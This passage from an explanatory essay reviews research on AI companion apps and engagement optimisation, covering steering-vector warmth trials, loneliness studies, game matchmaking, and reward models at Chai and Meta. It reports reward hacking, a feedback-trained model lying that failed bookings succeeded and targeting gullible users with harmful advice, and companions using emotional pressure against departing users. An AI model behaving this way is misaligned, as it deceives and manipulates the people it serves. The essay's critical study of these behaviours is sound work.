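Some of this was customers' anger at losing something they had paid for. Mentions of the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number of posts about mental health. To see how much was grief, two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and 40 of the 100 tied it to the complete loss of the user's Replika, even though the app still worked and the character still had its name.

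Negative posts did not rise in the same way in February 2022 or after another Replika update, so the change itself very probably caused the reaction. It is unclear how many users shared that reaction, since 3,784 people wrote all the posts and the app had around two million users.

On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companion. De Freitas and colleagues tested that remedy in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. People who imagined that an update had made their companion cold expected to mourn at an average level of 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for people who imagined an update that changed nothing. When the cold update came with an option to return to the old version, the average was 39.

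Improvements can have the same effect. In a similar experiment, people imagined that their companion had become able to talk to thousands more users and was in love with over 600 of them. They agreed the software was more capable but still expected to mourn.

*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) concludes from several studies of lost companions that users may not think they have the same companion even if the service keeps running and preserves its data. Character.AI's new owner could therefore keep every chat history and still upset people by changing how the characters behave. Noticing such changes also gives users some protection. If Ada began to push a political candidate, Karol might notice that she no longer sounded like herself, though a gradual change would be harder to spot.

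### Turning warmth up and down

Forum posts cannot show whether a companion's behaviour creates attachment or whether people who attach easily choose companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by giving people models that were relationship-seeking to different degrees. A relationship-seeking AI acts warmly, presents itself as human-like and tries to build a bond with the user. It might joke, reveal something personal or claim to have lived through what the user describes.

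The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before choosing its next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h stands for the model's own activations and v for the vector, the steered model carries on from

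h + λv,

where λ is a number that the researchers choose. When λ is zero the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it warmer and a negative one makes it more distant.

To find the steering vector v, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples of a conversation with two possible replies, one warm and one distant. They adjusted v until adding it made the warm reply more likely and the distant reply less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. They used v instead of a written instruction to be friendly, which would have been simpler, because participants could have undone an instruction by asking the model to behave differently. In simulations, such requests shifted models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

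In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of their earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

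The table gives the average difference between people with warm models and people with distant ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm models compared with distant ones |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
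| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

A six-point rise in sadness is modest, but it came from short daily chats with a model the researchers picked. People who design their own companion and talk to it for hours might respond more strongly. Because the models were assigned at random, the warm ones must have caused the difference. The vector that added warmth also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the bond may be a response to flattery.

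Attachment and enjoyment peaked at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5). They were lower at λ = 1, where the model's displays of emotion may have started to seem strange. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were generally more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, more than halfway to the level at which attachment peaked.

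At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that they would shut down the servers, and participants could either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. Of those who reached this point, 44% stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high as in a trial with only one session, which suggests that politeness was not the only reason, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. On average, participants said goodbye to warm models no more often than to distant ones, because many also said goodbye to the most distant models. The goodbyes are therefore weaker evidence than the questionnaires for the effect of warmth.

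### Wanting more while liking less

Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the distant models in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, as the novelty wore off. A company that trains its model on people's reactions to single conversations would overestimate how much they will enjoy its warmth over time. Over the same month, separation distress rose, and it rose faster with the warm models.

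After four weeks, people who talked to warm models had the same emotional health as those who talked to distant ones, to within about a twentieth of a standard deviation. There was no clear difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social ties. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this effect also shrank. Those who discussed personal matters had marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, but no worse than those who had a single session, so the personal conversations seem to have been unhelpful rather than harmful.

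Kirk and colleagues then fitted two trend lines for each person, one to how much the person liked the AI and one to how sad the person was when the week's conversations ended. They treated this sadness as a measure of wanting.

- For 45.2% of people, both liking and wanting rose.
- For 18.1%, both fell.
- For 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell.
- For 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell.

The researchers describe the last pattern as a signal of dependency, since people who are addicted to something often crave it more while enjoying it less. They estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 people who get a warm model instead of a distant one. This figure is what epidemiologists call the number needed to harm, and it comes from a simple formula:

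number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with a warm model − risk with a distant model).

One extra case per 23 people is a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, against about 21% with distant ones. Most of the people who showed it with a warm model would therefore have shown it with a distant one too. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a distant one, at one extra case per 11 people, or about nine percentage points.

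The classification depends only on the direction of the two lines. It includes people whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly, so the result does not mean that one user in 23 became addicted. Sadness rose for 68% of participants, and most of the average rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. Participants were also earning £12 an hour, and some may have been sorry to lose the income. None of this accounts for the difference between warm and distant models, but it makes the overall figure of 23.0% a poor estimate of how many people become dependent.

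Giving the AI memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants did notice it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose model had memory gave an average of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among those whose model had none. But memory did not affect how much they liked the AI or how they fared, and it moved them only three points towards seeing it as a friend. One reason may be that warm models seemed to know people personally even without memory.

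A month may also be too short for shared history to matter much. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reports that users grieved when a December 2020 update erased what Replika had learned about them, in some cases over years.

Warm models also changed what people believed about AI in general. After four weeks, participants with warm models rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and nearly 5 points higher on whether they really are conscious and have feelings. Most still thought that AI was not conscious, and a single session had no detectable effect on whether people believed it was. Nobody had set the models to argue for AI consciousness, but the warm ones talked as though they had feelings, and some people came to take the idea more seriously. The trial found a small shift, across a broad sample of adults, toward the kind of belief Blake Lemoine held about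 LaMDA's sentience, which on its own could have been one man's eccentricity.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

The best case for companion apps begins with people who have nobody else to talk to. A companion doesn't judge, and it is available at three in the morning, when a friend might be asleep or tired of hearing about the problem. In a study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. These are self-reports, but if they are accurate, even a small share would matter a great deal.

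De Freitas and colleagues also found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube videos or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came mainly from feeling heard. It recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. In a six-week study, college students who used an AI companion designed for well-being became less lonely than students without it. They also felt more connected to their university, which is some of the better evidence that a companion can serve as a secure base.

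A 2026 trial at the University of British Columbia found no such lasting benefit. In the trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam was no better than journaling at easing loneliness, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners.

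These results conflict less than they seem to. Sam reduced negative mood immediately after a chat, and by more than journaling did, which fits the finding that companions bring relief in the moment. Li's team also measured loneliness after two weeks, when brief relief would no longer show. The studies also used different comparison groups. In the six-week study, the students without the app had no substitute activity, so part of the app's apparent benefit could have come from having a daily routine or expecting to feel better. Li's trial allowed for this by giving the control group a journal.

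The human partners had some advantages over Sam. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the students paired with each other had briefly met face to face before they began texting. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of these students exchanged contact details at the end. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, though Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that memory might not have helped much.

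The students were also not very lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement. That cannot be the whole explanation, because texting a person did help similar students. But it does limit how far the trial's results apply to someone like a housebound widower, who may have nobody to talk to except a chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says that companions could still be valuable for isolated people such as the elderly. But *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which heavy, dependent use made loneliness worse, particularly for people with little human support. Isolated people may therefore stand to benefit most from companions and also be at the greatest risk.

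Dunn and Dunigan Folk also surveyed 2,000 adults four times over a year. They linked increases in chatbot use to greater loneliness, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Surveys like this cannot rule out that something else, such as a break-up, caused both.

A companion app can become a channel for influence even if it relieves loneliness only for an evening. People then have a reason to come back the next day, and if they are just as lonely a month later, they will still have that reason.

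### Which traits deepen the bond

Warmth is the only trait that a long randomised trial has shown to strengthen attachment, and the evidence on other traits is thinner. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) examine four traits in detail and fourteen more briefly. For each of the four, they propose causes, such as commercial pressure, and possible harms, such as a loss of autonomy. They drew their examples from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and they say that most of the causal links are hypotheses for others to test.

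Some AI companions appear anxious about being left, expressing jealousy and complaining of neglect. This behaviour is well documented. Reddit users describe possessive Replikas, and De Freitas reports an audit in which all five companion platforms examined used emotional pressure to delay people who tried to leave. Knox and colleagues suggest that companies produce this behaviour by tuning for engagement, but that link is speculative. A model could also have learned it from jealous lovers in fiction, and some users ask for it, since Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues also claim that such companions draw people away from their friends, which is plausible but largely untested.

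Companions can also make people feel protective. In one experiment, participants were more likely to leave a small humanoid robot on if it objected fearfully to being switched off, and many gave compassion as their reason. Knox and colleagues suggest that people might refuse to shut down an AI they cared about even if they believed it was dangerous, but this goes far beyond what the experiment showed. De Freitas makes the more modest prediction that appeals to protect an AI will work better on people who are already attached to it. Nobody appears to have tested either idea.

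A third trait is that these relationships have no natural end. Human friendships often fade when people move away or their lives change, while an AI companion can remain available indefinitely. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of her if their conversations ever had to stop. They propose that companions could grow more independent over time, as some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized virtual pets from the 1990s, did. A well-kept Tamagotchi could find a partner and leave home. Whether this would make users better off is speculative, and the researchers concede that the endings of human relationships also cause profound suffering.

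The remaining trait, a company's ability to discontinue the product, makes a bond more painful to lose but not necessarily deeper. Replika's users showed that this distress is real, though the suggestion that such a loss could contribute to suicides remains speculative. An older example is Pet Society, a game about looking after virtual pets. When Electronic Arts closed it in 2013, players who still cared for their pets protested online. The pets could not hold a conversation, so for some players the daily work of looking after them may have been enough to create an attachment.

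## Algorithms trained to keep people playing and talking

Engagement optimisation, the subject of the argument's third premise, means automatically adjusting a product to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits. Knox and colleagues suspect that it makes AI companions clingy. Whether or not they are right, the practice is well documented, since several companies have published their methods.

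The studio behind the puzzle game Karol plays records how he plays, and a model uses the data to predict his churn risk, the chance that he will stop playing. If the risk is high, the game changes something, perhaps by making the next level easier. The studio then checks whether the change kept players like Karol for longer and uses the result to improve the next prediction. Companies usually check this with an A/B test, randomly giving some users a new version of the product and others the old one.

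Free games depend on this loop more than paid games do, because a studio that sells a game at a fixed price earns the same whether or not the buyer finishes it, as Tampere University points out.

### Choosing an opponent

Most online games try to match players of similar skill, on the theory that people enjoy fair matches. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), a team from the games company Electronic Arts (EA) and two universities, argued that the fairest match is not always the one that keeps people playing. In one of EA's games, 5.1% of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for a week, compared with about 2.6% after two losses and a win, 3.7% after three wins, and 4.9% after two wins and a loss.

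Their engagement-optimised matchmaking has four steps:

1. Use the skill ratings of two waiting players to estimate how likely each is to win.
2. Use each player's recent matches to predict their churn risk after each possible result.
3. Weight those risks by the chance of each result, then add the two players' risks together.
4. Repeat this for every possible pair, and choose the set of pairings with the lowest total risk.

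If p is a player's chance of winning and the game has no draws, the third step gives each player a risk of

p × (risk after a win) + (1 − p) × (risk after a loss).

This example uses the churn risks from EA's game, but the players and their chances of winning are invented. Ana and Ben are equally strong, and both have just lost twice. Cleo and Dev are equally weak, and both have just won twice. Equal players each have a 50% chance of winning, and a strong player beats a weak one 90% of the time.

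The fairest pairing is Ana against Ben and Cleo against Dev. Ana's risk is then 0.5 × 2.6% + 0.5 × 5.1%, or 3.85%. If she plays Cleo instead, her risk falls to 0.9 × 2.6% + 0.1 × 5.1%, or 2.85%.

| Player | Risk in the fair pairing | Risk if Ana plays Cleo and Ben plays Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.85% | 2.85% |
| Ben | 3.85% | 2.85% |
| Cleo | 4.30% | 4.78% |
| Dev | 4.30% | 4.78% |
| Total | 16.30% | 15.26% |

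The algorithm therefore chooses the lopsided matches. (Swapping Cleo and Dev gives the same total.) Across a hundred such groups of four, about one more player would stay. Cleo and Dev will probably lose and are now more likely to quit, but Ana and Ben's gains outweigh this in the total.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. It kept an average of 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill when 200 to 500 players were waiting, but slightly fewer when 100 were waiting. They calculated that the 0.7% would compound to 15% over twenty rounds. However, only about 52% of the simulated players stayed after each round, because the simulation counted anyone who took an eight-hour break as having left. At that rate, about two players in a million would last twenty rounds, so a 15% gain would mean less than one extra player per million.

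A more serious weakness is that the same churn model chose the pairings and decided which simulated players left. The result therefore holds only if the model is right about what makes people leave, and it may not be. Tired players, for example, might both lose more and stop sooner, in which case giving them a win would not keep them playing.

The paper reports no test on live players, although it notes that a studio could use the same method to maximise spending. A patent on such a method would be even weaker evidence of its use, because companies patent many things they never build. Studios do test matchmaking on live players. *CUPID* (2024) describes an A/B test in a mobile battle game with millions of players. The test measured how often people quit and how many battles they played, but the system was designed to make matches fairer and give players the positions they wanted. Neither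 paper shows that a released game arranges lopsided matches to keep people playing.

### Adjusting the difficulty

The evidence of real use is better for dynamic difficulty adjustment, which makes a game easier or harder depending on how the player is doing. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), also from EA, treats a player's progress as a map of levels and attempts, with some chance of quitting at each point. The system sets the difficulty at each point to maximise the player's expected time on the map. EA used it in several games and reported up to 9% more engagement, with no clear effect on revenue. The 9% was presumably the best result, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

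The mobile game maker Playtika ran a larger test, which measured completion rates instead. *DL-DDA* (2021) reports that a machine-learning system set the number of points that about 200,000 players needed to complete an eight-day mini-game, while designers' hand-written rules set it for about 800,000 others. Completion rates varied much less between groups of players under the machine-learning system. This shows that a studio can control how hard a game is for each kind of player, but not that doing so keeps them playing.

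Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) studied the commercial side in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*. Columbia Business School summarises their advice as making games easier, especially for players at risk of leaving, and putting engagement ahead of immediate revenue. Many players stuck on a level would be grateful for this. But if an algorithm has made the game easier without the player knowing, a player who finally wins may credit their own skill. Research on difficulty adjustment has also found mixed effects on enjoyment.

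### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

A companion app can change every sentence that Karol's companion Ada sends him, while a puzzle game can change only a few things about his evening. The clearest early account of how to do this comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with two models. The first is a language model that writes the replies. It was trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. The second is a reward model that scores each reply by how likely it is to keep the user engaged.

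The reward model needed examples of good and bad replies, and Chai got them from its users without asking anybody to judge anything. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back and bad if the conversation ended there. The company had 50 million partial conversations to learn from. When a user sends a message, the first model drafts N replies, usually four, and the app sends the one with the highest score:

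chosen reply = the draft r for which R(r) is largest,

where R(r) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the user will carry on.

Suppose Karol tells Ada that the call with his brother went badly. One draft suggests going round to see him, and the reward model gives it a 60% chance of an answer. Another asks what his brother said, and scores 85%. The app sends the question, which is a perfectly kind thing to ask. But if the app makes the same choice every evening, Ada will seldom suggest anything that involves putting down the phone. (The scores are invented.)

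Chai tested three versions of the reward model for thirty days on separate groups of new users. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third predicted both. The table shows each version's change relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
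|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had stayed for a month without the reward model, a 30% improvement would make it 13%. The paper is also unfinished in places, with "X%" in place of some results. But the main comparison used random groups of real users, and the gain in retention was far larger than its margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. This is persuasive AI by the broad definition because it changed what people did, though whether the same methods could change their opinions is a separate question.

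### Meta's successors

Meta has since used more elaborate versions of this method on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team compares developing the model to climbing a mountain in the dark by repeatedly sampling the ground nearby, estimating which way is up and taking a step. Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users interacted with them.

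The twelfth version was the exception. In 70.7% of comparisons, a reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's, but real users engaged with it slightly less deeply. Training had done more to raise the new version's score, partly through a burst of emojis, than to make it appeal to people, a problem researchers call reward hacking. The team now treats a win rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning.

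Nie and colleagues also decided against training the model directly on users' reactions. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter. Meta relied mainly on paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. It used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation only to help select training examples. This method is more cautious than Chai's, but its goal is still engagement.

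An earlier Meta experiment shows why they were wary. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's general assistant to earn more heart-shaped "love" reactions, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that put most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so this meant about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began to say goodbye unprompted, and did so repeatedly to one user who typed gibberish, because farewells had often earned hearts in the past.

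The loop is also getting faster. A/B tests take days and use up real users' time. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, 2026) presents a score that predicts their results before any user sees the new model. In 113 comparisons, it never predicted the wrong direction of change in engagement, while a simpler score did so 31 times. Meta has used the new score to choose between versions of a model and to adjust the instructions that models receive.

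### Manipulation that nobody planned

Meta's farewells were silly and easy to spot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same process could produce something worse in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

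Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and could not see what had happened. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. In the conversations about personal problems, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because the simulated users approved of replies that supported what they already wanted.

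Real people would often object to such replies, so the researchers made only 2% of the users in these conversations gullible or overdependent. The model learned to recognise them and give harmful advice mainly to them. Training favours this behaviour even if nobody at the company has thought about vulnerable users. If 98 users in 100 reward sound advice and two reward only encouragement, a model that always gives sound advice pleases 98 and one that always encourages pleases two, but a model that tells the users apart pleases all 100.

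Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the lies about bookings. But the trained model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful models, which behaved well with almost everyone.

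The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded, and they admit that one of their set-ups was unrealistic. The results therefore show that manipulation can emerge from feedback, but not how often it does in products. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misalignment emerging in models that compete for an audience, but it also draws on work with simulated users.

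In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 530 real people in 52 countries. They trained models on ratings that the participants and others had given to chatbots' replies two years earlier. The participants then talked to the trained models and an untrained one without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained models, which were also more sycophantic (by half a point on a ten-point scale) and more relationship-seeking (by 0.63 points), although nobody had asked for either trait. These changes are far milder than encouraging theft. Specific, relevant content also predicted high ratings better than flattery or warmth did.

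The same experiment also tested simulated users. Language models that played the participants and held their own conversations ranked the chatbots in the same overall order as the real people did. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Their preferences also gave less weight to relationship-seeking than real people's did. Simulations like those of Williams and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how individuals respond, and may understate how strongly people reward a chatbot for acting like a friend.

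### Would training for long-term loyalty fix this?

A company could reply that these problems come from training on the wrong measure. Flattery may earn positive feedback today, but people tire of it, and they are unlikely to keep using an app that lies about their flights. Training a product on whether users are still there months later might make it honest and useful.

Some of the evidence supports treating retention and compulsive use as different things. Of the three reward models in Chai's test, the one that produced the longest conversations retained the fewest users. Avoiding replies that people disliked improved retention much more than prolonging the chat did. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a live chatbot with about 6,700 users in each group. The new version raised the share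 of users who came back after a week by 2.6 percentage points, while the total time people spent talking did not change.

But people can keep coming back to something that does them no good. In the four-week trial of warm and distant models, many participants grew sadder about the conversations ending even as they enjoyed them less. Leaving can also be hard. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companions, points out that copying the chat log elsewhere may not bring the same character back. A teenager who stays to avoid losing a friend counts towards retention the same as one who stays because the app helps.

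*SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI tunes the instructions for its mental-health chatbot, Ash, to increase the number of users who return the next day. The company first rejects any version that does worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. The paper defends retention as an adequate stand-in for benefit because people who use Ash more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. The safety tests matter, and this correlation is a reasonable start. But people whose mood is improving may find it easier to keep up a daily habit, and someone who recovers fully has less reason to come back.

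Next-day return is also very different from long-term loyalty. Irvine and colleagues say retention is difficult and expensive to measure, because a company has to keep the same chatbot running for the whole period it wants to study. Han and colleagues found that retention is hard to predict from single replies. Companies therefore use hearts, next-day visits and week-long tests instead. The objection assumes that they optimize for long-term loyalty, which they seldom do.

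Even a good measure of long-term retention could miss harm to the users most at risk. If a companion harmed the most vulnerable 2% of its users so badly that they all left, retention would fall by only 2%, assuming they had otherwise been as likely to stay as anyone else. Chai's thirty-day test had a margin of error of 4.5 points, so it could not have reliably detected that loss.

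## Dark patterns in games and in conversation

Automated tuning is one way to hold people's attention, but game designers were using many other standard techniques well before anyone trained a chatbot on its users' replies. Some of these techniques are dark patterns and others are ordinary entertainment, and the two can be hard to tell apart on the screen.

### What games exploit

*Level Up or Game Over* (2024) describes one of the earliest catalogues of dark patterns in games, in which Zagal and colleagues sort the patterns by whether they exploit players' time, money or social ties. According to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), the website DarkPattern.games ranks mobile games using a similar list that adds a group for psychological tricks.

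Suppose Karol's puzzle game gives him a small prize each day he opens it and a large one on the seventh day. If he misses day six, the count goes back to zero. The game is no more fun on day six than on day one, but he loses more by skipping it. An event that offers a costume for only two weeks puts similar pressure on him to play throughout that period. Other games make players wait, for example by refilling lost lives slowly, and then charge them to skip the delay.

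Patterns that exploit money often hide what something costs. If the game sells gems in packs of 500 for $5 and a hat costs 600 gems, Karol has to spend $10, and the 400 gems left over make the next hat look cheap. Loot boxes go further, because nobody can say in advance what a particular item will cost. If each box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item Karol wants, he will need 100 boxes on average, or $200. The chance that he still lacks it after n boxes is

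0.99ⁿ,

which is about 37% after 100 boxes and 13% after 200. (The prices and odds are invented.) If he has spent $200 without success, he is no closer to the item than when he started, though it may not feel that way.

Games can also use a player's friends to keep him playing. If a weekend event needs a team of five and Karol doesn't play, the other four miss out on the prize. Many games also press players to recruit friends for a reward, and Karol may have to share his contacts to claim it. The company then has data about his friends, who haven't agreed to anything.

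A game can create a sense of obligation even when no other person is involved. Tamagotchi owners knew that the pet was a toy, and it could not speak to them, but it died if they neglected it. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the sociologist Sherry Turkle's comment that such objects "push on our evolutionary buttons".

It is hard to say how much each of these designs changes what players do. *Level Up or Game Over* called the research on mobile games limited. Comparing games with and without streaks would not reveal much about their effect, because a studio that can afford to run daily events can probably also afford to make a better game. A/B tests could measure these effects, but the tests that EA and Playtika published concern difficulty, not streaks or loot boxes. The evidence is better for one pattern in companion apps, where researchers have run the experiments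 themselves.

### The same patterns in conversation

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 known dark patterns that could appear in a chatbot. The researchers, at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, selected them from hundreds of existing classifications. The patterns fall into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading people, prolonging use, faking a social bond, and pushing people to spend. Some of the examples come from real products and others are hypothetical, so the list doesn't show how often chatbots use these patterns.

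Several patterns carry over from games with little change.

| What the pattern exploits | In a game | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to break a run | A prize for playing every day | Replika's rewards for logging in every day for a week |
| Interest in what comes next | Part of the game for free, then a paywall | A blurred "romantic selfie" that only subscribers can open |
| A sense of obligation | A team that needs the player | A companion that claims to feel neglected |
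| Fear of losing something | Paying to keep earned rewards | Paying to keep a companion's memories (hypothetical so far) |

Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint about Replika in which a user tried to open a selfie and found that it required payment. The chatbot replied, "No worries! Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The companion presented the subscription as something the couple might do one day, whereas a pop-up would have presented it as a purchase.

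Most people close a pop-up without a second thought, but leaving a question unanswered feels rude. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that human-like and cute designs lead users to see an interface as having intentions and caring about them. Michal Luria, who co-wrote the taxonomy, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this does not change how their brains respond.

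A dark pattern in conversation is also harder to inspect. A regulator can photograph a misleading button, and every user sees the same one. A chatbot's wording depends on the conversation, may draw on something the user said an hour earlier, and will probably differ next time. Perhaps no one at the company wrote or wanted the line. Joshi and colleagues still count it as a dark pattern because they judge designs by their effect on the user. They add that only some platforms show these patterns, which suggests that companies' choices matter even when a model produces the words.

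In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Luria described the closest equivalent of infinite scrolling. A chatbot can end every reply with another question or suggestion, just as a social media feed never runs out of posts. ChatGPT has also used teasers, offering to reveal something if users want to hear it. Other dark patterns still rely on buttons. The app Cute AI asks departing users to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Even ChatGPT's reminder to take a break, which OpenAI introduced to protect people in long conversations, has a prominent button for carrying on and a faint one labelled "This was helpful".

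The taxonomy is very broad. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, both chatbots asked for the dimensions of the room, and the report counts this as coaxing people into disclosing too much. A human decorator would have asked the same thing. The taxonomy also includes hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, though many of these don't benefit the company. Joshi and colleagues accept that many of the patterns are harmful only in combination, and that some users want them. They would rule out only a few in all circumstances, including playing on users' emotions and targeting people when they are vulnerable. They had no evidence that any company targets vulnerable people in this way.

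### What companions do when users say goodbye

One way of playing on users' emotions is easy to study because it happens at a predictable moment, when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. These users have said they intend to leave, so a reply that keeps them there works against their stated intention.

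The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched real conversations for 60 common farewell expressions and found at least one in 23% of chats with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of chats with two newer companions. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the search covered the whole conversation and a word like "goodbye" is more likely to appear somewhere in a longer one.

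They then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, 1,200 times in all, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

Flourish, a well-being app, never gave a manipulative reply. The other five apps did in 37.4% of 1,000 cases (an earlier version of the paper reported 43%). The manipulative replies fell into six types.

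| Tactic | What the companion does | Share of the 1,000 farewells |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 12.8% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 7.9% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 7.4% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 5.8% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user needs its permission to leave | 5.0% |
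| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 1.2% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 37.4% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The rate varied widely between apps, from 59% on PolyBuzz and 57% on Talkie to 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Chai's low rate is surprising because the company has published work on tuning replies for engagement. The researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app, but the result is still a reason to doubt that engagement training alone explains clingy farewells. De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

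On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the replies may come from the role the character was written to play. If a jealous vampire grabs the user's arm, his creator probably intended him to act that way, and the script for the imaginary user didn't specify whether that user wanted a jealous vampire.

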